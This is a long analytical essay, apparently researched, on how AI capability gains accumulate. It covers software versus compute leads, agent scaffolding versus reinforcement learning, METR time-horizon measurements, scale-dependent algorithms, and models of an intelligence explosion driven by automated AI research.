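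The effect in the worked example would also have been hard for the test to detect. If software efficiency suddenly doubled there, software's growth rate would drop by about 35%, but compute would keep growing as before, so overall progress would slow by only 16%. That slowdown would then shrink as software returned to its old path. Irregular advances in a small dataset could easily hide it. The test has a further problem if the records combine gains from hardware, spending and better designs. Christiano thinks the clawbacks on different inputs average zero, so he too would expect no clear effect in mixed data. A better test would separate software advances from the rest.

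### Language-model agents since 2023

Christiano was thinking of language-model agents, and his forecast can now be compared with more than three years of history. He assumed that companies were spending far less on agents than on scaling up language models. By agents he mainly meant what researchers now call scaffolding, the prompts and surrounding code that divide a task into steps a person can follow.

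Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He expected developers to improve agents instead by training them end to end with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. He said AutoGPT did not work, and he knew of no fair example where handing parts of a task to separate sub-processes beat good prompting. Another commenter offered the counterexample of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code and did worse when its designers removed parts of its scaffolding. Habryka accepted the example but thought that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would probably rely on reinforcement learning and add only a little scaffolding.

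Christiano replied that end-to-end optimisation would probably make "at most marginal differences in efficacy". He expected a growing gap between models that answer immediately and models that reason in steps, use tools and divide tasks. He gave a 50% chance that dividing tasks, with each part given only some of the information, would help about as much as chain of thought. He also predicted that models trained end to end would keep using reasoning steps and tools that people could at least superficially understand.

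#### What happened to the methods

Habryka's forecast about training has been more accurate so far. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Reinforcement learning has been harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

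Elaborate scaffolding has mattered less than one might expect. In February, METR (2026), formerly ARC Evals, tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against its own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct only lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how often the commercial agent came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

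These results have limits. The commercial agents are designed for a person to check their work, while METR's tasks run without one, and METR thought small changes to its versions of the products might have helped moderately. It also used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version trained for Codex, though it doubted that the Codex version would have more than doubled the result. The text allowance probably didn't hold the agents back, since quadrupling Claude Code's allowance barely changed its result. The comparison was also between scaffolds, not between a scaffold and none, since even ReAct gives the model tools and many steps.

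Christiano's claim that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference looks wrong for coding and mathematics, but his prediction about how trained agents would work looks more accurate. Claude Code can start sub-agents to search code or plan. In one run, METR watched Claude Opus 4.5 write a four-step plan and follow it to the end, even after finding that the solution was poor.

Habryka's account implies a larger clawback than Christiano guessed, though neither of them discussed this. If reinforcement learning taught models to do what scaffolding had made them do, much of the scaffolding of 2023 became redundant. An improvement to it would have helped for a year or two and then been worth almost nothing, so its clawback would have been close to 1. This could happen even if researchers still had easy scaffolding ideas left, because a new method replaced the old one. An early agent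 might still have had a lasting effect if developers learned from it which tasks to train on, or if it led investors to believe that agents would sell.

#### What happened to money and capability

Agents did become a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's annual revenue rate of more than $65 billion to coding and agentic tasks. This is revenue, not research spending, but it supports Christiano's expectation that investment in agents would grow from a small base. It also supports the momentum view, since revenue on that scale can pay for a great deal of compute. Developers' spending on agents is now hard to separate from their spending on models, because training a model with reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks counts as both scaling up the model and improving the agent.

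METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on the tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at a 50% success rate as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.) The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that skills useful for AI research were still improving fast and that the improvement was becoming harder to measure.

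A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About half of the growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5, on a log scale, falls within the 2-to-30-minute range.

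Results outside METR's main tasks are weaker. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart suggests. Newsroom America reports that in METR's newer tests, some of which call for judgment, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of the evaluations useful.

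#### Why this history does not settle the question

Agents improved quickly after 2023, and on METR's main measure they improved faster than before. This does not refute Christiano, because clawback means that later progress is slower than it would have been without the earlier gain. Progress on agents could have doubled in speed and still have been slowed in this way.

It is also unclear which early gain to look for. Christiano was defending the publication of more information about agents, but the report that ARC Evals published soon after his post left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had tested. The popularity of AutoGPT might count as an early gain. It may have used up ideas that developers would have found later anyway, brought in money that sped up everything afterwards, or made no difference because reinforcement learning soon replaced most of what it did. All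 three possibilities are compatible with how agents developed.

Any slowing effect would be hard to isolate because budgets, chips and training methods all improved at the same time. By late 2026, AI was also speeding up some of the research itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found this at Anthropic. Even without these changes, the effect might be too small to see. If half of a one-month gain were later lost, the difference would be about 0.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its recent pace, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 is 11 points wide.

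## Which compute gains last, and how they feed software progress

Christiano expected a day gained through compute to bring transformative AI forward by more than a day. This is true only if the extra compute lasts, and some of the quickest ways to get more compute give only a short-lived advantage.

### Borrowed and lasting gains

Buying every available GPU at once, as in Christiano's example, gives companies compute earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Once they reach the date when they would have bought those chips anyway, the only gain left is the software improvements they discovered in the meantime.

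A one-time purchase of extra chips loses value over time even if the industry still buys everything it had planned to buy later. If total compute quadruples every year, as in the worked example, the extra batch's share of the total falls to a quarter of its original size after one year and to a sixty-fourth after three. A day gained this way would be worth 0.45 days after one year and 0.10 after three, slightly less than a day gained through software. The extra compute keeps its value only if it grows along with the rest.

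Better chips come close to doing this. If engineers find a way to get 1% more computation per dollar, every later chip that uses it is 1% better, and the next generation starts from there. Like software research, chip research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so an early discovery loses some of its value. But it loses value slowly if research effort grows slowly, which is plausible in an industry as large as chip making. If effort grew 10% a year and λ were again 0.5, an early improvement would take over 14 years to lose half its value. A day gained through it would be worth 1.5 days after three years.

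It is less clear whether the gains from factories and power plants last. A chip factory that opens a year early produces more chips from then on, but its output is a shrinking share of a growing industry. The gain lasts only if later factories also open a year early. Other shortages can also limit the gain. A data centre needs processors, memory and electricity, so extra electricity adds no compute while memory is in short supply.

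The worked example can include extra compute that fades. If the extra compute's share of the total shrinks at rate δ (delta), a day gained through compute is worth, after *t* years,

e^(−δ*t*) + [λ*h*/(λ*g* − δ)] · (e^(−δ*t*) − e^(−λ*gt*)) days.

The first term is the extra compute that remains, and the second is the software that researchers discovered with it. As before, compute grows 4x a year, software improves 3x a year and λ is 0.5.

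| What happens to the extra compute | Worth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows along with all other compute | 1.40 days | 1.69 days | 1.77 days |
| Its share halves every five years | 1.24 days | 1.19 days | 0.96 days |
| Its share halves every two years | 1.04 days | 0.72 days | 0.41 days |
| Its share halves every six months (a one-off batch of chips) | 0.45 days | 0.10 days | 0.02 days |

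If transformative AI is three years away, the clawback on compute is negative only if the share takes more than about 3.3 years to halve. Better chips would probably meet this condition, and an early purchase would not. Factories and power supply would meet it if building them early also made later construction happen sooner.

Some of the compute growth of recent years came from an overhang in chip making. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly for video games, and their factories could easily switch to new designs. AI developers could therefore get many more chips without waiting for new factories. They can keep using that capacity, so the gain lasts, unlike the gain from buying next year's chips early. But developers can take over existing capacity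 only once, and taking it sooner leaves less for later.

### Experiments

Extra compute speeds up software research partly by letting researchers run more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis which found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In one of their own calculations, they assume that training takes only a tenth of research and development compute.

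OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If those losses would hurt equally, a given percentage of compute is worth more to these researchers than the same percentage of staff. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute limits their work at least as much as staff numbers do.

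A lasting compute gain can grow more when a larger share of AI progress comes from software. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80%, with labour and experimental compute both contributing to it. At 60%, a day gained through lasting compute would eventually be worth 2.5 days in the compute-only model, compared with 1.79 in the worked example.

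### Methods that work better at scale

Compute can also raise software efficiency without any new discovery, because some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT studied this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), where they tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated.

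They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the Transformer. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for methods they had not tested, the total saving at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

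They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The prediction error that training can remove fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for Transformers and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs, where *C* is training compute. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had nearly the same exponent, −0.089, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

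The other change that depends on scale is the balance between a model's size and its training data. Kaplan scaling, the advice from 2020, was to spend most extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula, not new experiments, to calculate how much compute the earlier advice would waste, and the waste grows in very large runs.

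| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other improvements in the calculation | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the total, and the difference could come from better data, improvements the researchers left out or errors in the extrapolation.

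The extrapolation is long. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended curves that begin at 10^16 operations to more than a million times as much compute. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger would change the total gain to between 485x and 35,860x. The two changes would still account for most of the gain. But careful tuning might have made large LSTMs work better, and nobody knows how many developers followed the Kaplan advice. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to training.

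Later evidence on individual methods is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, as a 2x gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that put the gain at 7x and 20x and found that it grows with scale. Gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly. Data filtering may become less useful with scale, since one study that Forethought cites found that it helps small training runs and harms very large ones.

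#### What this does to the two gains

Forethought, a research organisation, also reports that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training compute grew. By its figures, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, or about half as much on a log scale, if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. These figures seem to come from an earlier version of the MIT paper.

If half of the software growth in the worked example happens automatically as compute grows, compute directly supplies 78% of progress instead of 56%. A day gained through lasting compute is then eventually worth 1.28 days instead of 1.79, because a developer needs less extra compute to gain the first day. A given amount of extra compute still brings the date forward by the same amount in the end, but more of the benefit comes immediately.

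Scale-dependent methods also change how much of an early software gain lasts. A method with the Transformer's scaling that cuts compute needs by a factor of 7.9 today would cut them by a factor of about 13.5 after a year if compute quadrupled, a gain about a quarter larger on a log scale. If there were an even chance that somebody else would have found the method by then, the expected gain on that scale would be 63% of the original instead of 50%. But Forethought argues that larger training runs make such methods easier to notice, since even a clumsy version of the Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. If so, somebody else would be more likely to find the method soon, and less of the early gain would last.

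The rate of software progress is also hard to measure because it depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with two older designs. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grew about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stayed at twofold. Using LSTMs as the baseline therefore credits software with growth that, measured against Transformers, comes entirely from compute.

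### A forecast that depends on compute

If compute drives so much of software progress, slower compute growth should slow AI twice, by making training runs smaller than they would have been and by slowing the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues used their compute-only research equation to estimate the effect on time horizons. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by γ (gamma) percent, then in the long run

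growth of the time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

The 1 stands for larger training runs and λ/β for the software progress that compute makes possible. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To check whether γ is constant, they looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. The Llama horizons came from METR's own tasks, though the measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, which explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906).

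The larger models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that every Llama 3.1 model was trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little data for its size. The researchers corrected for this by calculating how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same performance, which raised R² to 0.949. The corrected slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

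This result supports only part of the model. Because the methods are the same within each family, the comparison cannot show whether extra compute helps find better methods. It also covers only two families, and the researchers did not consider it decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. Compute would grow at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The forecast assumes that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate and that computation per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because more of the progress needed for 80% reliability would happen after compute growth slows.

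If the fall-off among the largest models is real and γ shrinks as compute grows, AI would reach week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

#### Adding human researchers

Including human labour changes the forecast only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues modelled research as needing people as well as compute, they found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference disappears if companies also slow their hiring, which is plausible because the same investment pays for staff and compute.

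That calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research. OpenAI's survey suggests a lower weight, about 0.41, if losing 30% of compute slows research as much as losing 40% of staff. With that lower weight, a software gain in the worked example would halve in about 16 months, compared with 12 months in the compute-only version and 21 months with a weight of 0.67.

### The forecast against later results

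In the forecast's old trend, the time horizon doubled every seven months. Progress has since looked faster. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days. That partly reflects a change of tasks, but the old task set also gives a doubling time of 109 days.

At 89 days per doubling, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, the time horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours around the end of 2026. At seven months per doubling, it would get there in late 2028. The first date is an extrapolation, and it is too early if the easy range that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes inflated the recent pace.

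The forecast was mainly about what happens after compute growth slows, which OpenAI did not expect until about 2028, so the forecast could still be right about the delay. But the model behind it ties progress to compute growth, so faster progress without faster compute growth is a problem for the model.

One explanation is that developers shifted compute to reinforcement learning, where it helped more. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon is growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If so, this faster growth is also temporary, because developers can keep shifting compute to a new use only until it has a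 large share.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it compared capability trends. On three of its four measures, the best fit had separate trends for models that reason before answering and models that do not, and the reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. At about the same time, developers had also begun using more reinforcement learning and more compute to run each model, so the data cannot show which change mattered.

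Results from inside the companies are harder to explain with the compute-only model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

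This does not quite refute the model, because the model's software equation depends on experimental compute, which could have grown faster than training compute. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But if AI's help was the main cause, compute alone no longer determines how fast software improves.

Progress on OpenAI's real research tasks looks more like the old trend. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete around a quarter of the time roughly doubled or more in seven months. This is at least as fast as the old trend, but agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour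 tasks, a far lower success rate than METR's chart would suggest.

### How long compute can keep growing this fast

Much of the recent growth in training compute comes from sources that will run out. The largest is spending. If training costs kept growing about 3.5x a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $43 billion after three years and $150 billion after four.

Longer training runs also add compute, but this gain probably can't continue for long. Frontier training compute grows about 5x a year and the total stock of AI chips only 3.3x, and longer runs could explain the whole difference. If run lengths kept growing at the recent 1.53x a year, a run that takes three months now would take almost eleven months in three years. By the time it finished, researchers would probably have found better methods.

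Chip supply is already growing more slowly than it did at the start of the AI boom. AI may have used up much of the capacity it could take from other products, though the cause can't be determined from sales figures alone. Further growth depends more on new chip factories, memory production and power supply, which take longer to expand than budgets do. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2025 article in which Edelman and Ho expect compute growth to slow because lead times are getting longer.

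In late 2026, compute was not clearly holding back Anthropic, a leading developer. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress there, The Indian Express reported. But developers need more and more compute to run agents. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Chips that are running agents can't be used for training or experiments at the same time.

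Some recent progress may have come at the expense of later progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, might have improved because of an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR's later assessment makes this a less likely explanation for the whole year's progress, but it could still be true of a single model.

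Whether spending more today only brings later growth forward depends on when transformative AI arrives. As long as budgets keep rising, a developer that spends a day ahead of schedule can stay a day ahead. If budgets later reach a ceiling, the developer reaches it a day sooner but then has no more compute than it would have had on the original schedule, just as after an early purchase of chips.

If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which has recently been about 1.49x a year. On a log scale, this is about a quarter of the present rate, and in the compute-only model AI progress would eventually slow to about a quarter of its present pace. Once software progress had settled at its slower rate, a software gain would take about three and a half years to halve, instead of one year.

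## What changes when AI systems do the research

In the research equation used so far, people and compute improve AI software, but better software does not speed up the research. That was a reasonable simplification while people did nearly all the work. If AI systems did all the research, each software improvement would add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce would improve the software further.

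### How the loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Papers make the software more efficient, so the same chips can run more researchers. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the second takes six, and the third takes 18. One researcher completes the first doubling in two months, two researchers complete the second in three months, and four researchers complete the third in four and a half months. In this example, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

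If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling lasts a month and a half, and the third just over a month. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop the process before then.

Whether progress speeds up or slows depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the pace stays the same. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates without additional hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. In the toy examples, *r* is about 1.7 in the accelerating case and about 0.6 in the slowing case.

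The same condition follows from the version of the research equation that includes researchers. If AI does all the research, labour *L* grows in proportion to software efficiency *A*. With compute fixed, the growth rate of software is then

*h* ∝ *A*^(λα − β).

λα measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become. Growth accelerates if their ratio, *r* = λα/β, is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before.

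Progress accelerates only gently when *r* is slightly above 1. With λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, *r* is 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Progress can still be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, *r* is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year.

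### What automation does to clawback

A software gain fades only if something else that affects progress depends on the date rather than on the level of software. Suppose AI does all the research and compute stays fixed. Software then improves at a rate that depends only on its current level, so reaching one level a day early means reaching every later level a day early. The clawback is therefore zero for any value of *r*.

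If compute keeps growing, a world that is ahead because of better software has slightly less compute when it reaches each level than it would have without the lead, so it moves on slightly more slowly. In the worked example, compute grows 4x a year and λ is 0.5. If extra compute now adds AI researchers as well as experiments, the lead in days still halves every year, as it did when people did the research.

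An explosion reduces clawback because it is short. It might fit years of progress into three months, during which compute would grow only 41% and the software lead would shrink only 16%. Nearly all of the clawback would happen before AI took over the research.

| From the gain to automation | From automation to transformative AI | A day gained through software moves the date by | A day gained through compute moves the date by |
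|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.71 days | 1.23 days |
| 1 year | 3 months | 0.42 days | 1.46 days |
| 3 years | 3 months | 0.11 days | 1.71 days |
| 1 year | 3 years | 0.06 days | 1.74 days |

If automation is close and an explosion follows, a software day and a compute day are worth fairly similar amounts. If *r* is below 1, or if a shortage of compute holds back the research, transformative AI could still be years away after automation, and a software gain would keep fading during those years.

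This assumes that AI takes over the research once it reaches a certain level of capability. If developers instead waited until a fixed date, for example because of a law, an early gain would not bring automation forward.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from Epoch AI for several fields, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements these studies miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for research with a fixed amount of hardware.

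Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with a value for image recognition and adjusted it step by step.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Training gains make AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after pre-training | 4 |
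| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for new methods at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up more of the easy improvements before 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimated range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6. Several steps in the estimate are guesses, and their errors multiply. The first adjustment doubles *r* because small experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without that doubling, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

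The worked example is just as sensitive to its inputs. The version with human researchers gives them a weight of 0.67, which implies an *r* of 0.95. If the weight is instead 0.41, as OpenAI's survey suggests, *r* falls to 0.45. If the weight stays at 0.67 but software improves 10x a year instead of 3x, *r* rises to 2.0.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises two further problems with existing estimates of *r*. They measure how efficiently developers train AI, but the size of an AI workforce also depends on how efficiently developers run it. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the apparent return to research may have come from larger training runs, especially if many methods work better at scale. The true *r* at fixed compute would then be lower.

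Using a single *r* may also obscure a second obstacle to accelerating progress. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI helps research both by making AI workers cheaper to run and by letting them take over tasks that previously required people. Each effect has its own returns, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. A million cheap AI researchers would add little if every project still had to wait for a person to choose it.

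### How much progress an explosion might bring

Davidson and Houlden used their estimates to simulate what happens after AI fully automates research at a company. They assumed that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that every system is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast. Their central estimate is that software progress immediately becomes 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. They based this on surveys of AI researchers and a simple model of research.

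The simulation also assumes a limit on how much software can improve. As a rough guess, it puts the first AI systems that do the research at between a million and ten quadrillion times less efficient than the best possible software. *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit, so even an explosion eventually slows down.

Researchers estimated that, with compute held constant, there is about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with both software and compute improving, so three years corresponds to about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. The researchers did not put much faith in the exact numbers.

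Earlier AI systems could make the explosion smaller by using up many of the easy improvements before full automation. If full automation would make research 30 times as fast, less capable systems might already have made it ten times as fast. When Davidson and Houlden simulated a gradual build-up, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one stayed at about 60%, and the chance of fitting ten years into one rose to about 30%. But that simulation also started earlier, with a higher *r* and more room for improvement, so the increase does not show that a gradual build-up makes an explosion larger.

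### Whether compute would hold back the research

Critics of these forecasts argue that AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. Davidson discusses this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses an equation that economists normally apply to labour and machinery:

speed of software progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

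*K* is compute and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily each can replace the other. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with *K* still at 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ).

One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, software progress without more compute could never exceed about six times (2^2.5) today's pace.

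| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15. The equation behind *r* assumes ρ is 0, so it leaves out this limit.

Davidson thinks the economic estimates make compute look more limiting than it would be. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Over longer periods, firms find ways to use whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

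Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A critic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better software does not add any of those. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If such large experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed.

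That reply is weaker if many of the largest gains depend on scale, since small experiments may miss methods that only help in large runs. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, also relies heavily on his view that a limit below ten times today's speed is implausible. He formed that view by thinking through what abundant AI labour could do and by talking to AI researchers. Nobody has measured ρ well for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt they cite as inconclusive.

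Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is a much larger increase than three years of progress in one year, so the estimate does not conflict with the 60% forecast.

Even a sixfold limit on the software speedup allows fast progress. In the worked example, with compute still growing 4x a year, software improving six times as fast would make overall AI progress 3.2 times as fast. Three years of progress would take about 11 months, or longer if improvements became harder to find. A software lead would lose nearly half its value in those 11 months.

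### How much research AI was doing by late 2026

AI developers report that AI already does much of the work. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic reported in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

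These figures measure activity, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Estimates of productivity gains are lower and mostly self-reported. Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A METR experiment in early 2025 had found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

People also still direct the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, describes systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. But AI may be improving at these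 decisions too. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

AI agents seem to run out of good ideas sooner than people do. In another METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at the start, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. If this is typical, AI labour could use up the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

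#### Whether AI progress has accelerated

In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with METR's November estimate of 1.9 times, because the interval around that estimate includes values above and below two.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though Salvaggio stresses METR's uncertainty about this estimate. He also points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it was published.

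If METR is right, software research sped up by more than the overall figure suggests. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance does not by itself give a company more chips or data, so research must speed up much more than twofold to double the pace of overall progress. If compute had supplied half of progress and kept growing at its old rate, software would have had to improve 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, that would take almost eight times as much research effort.

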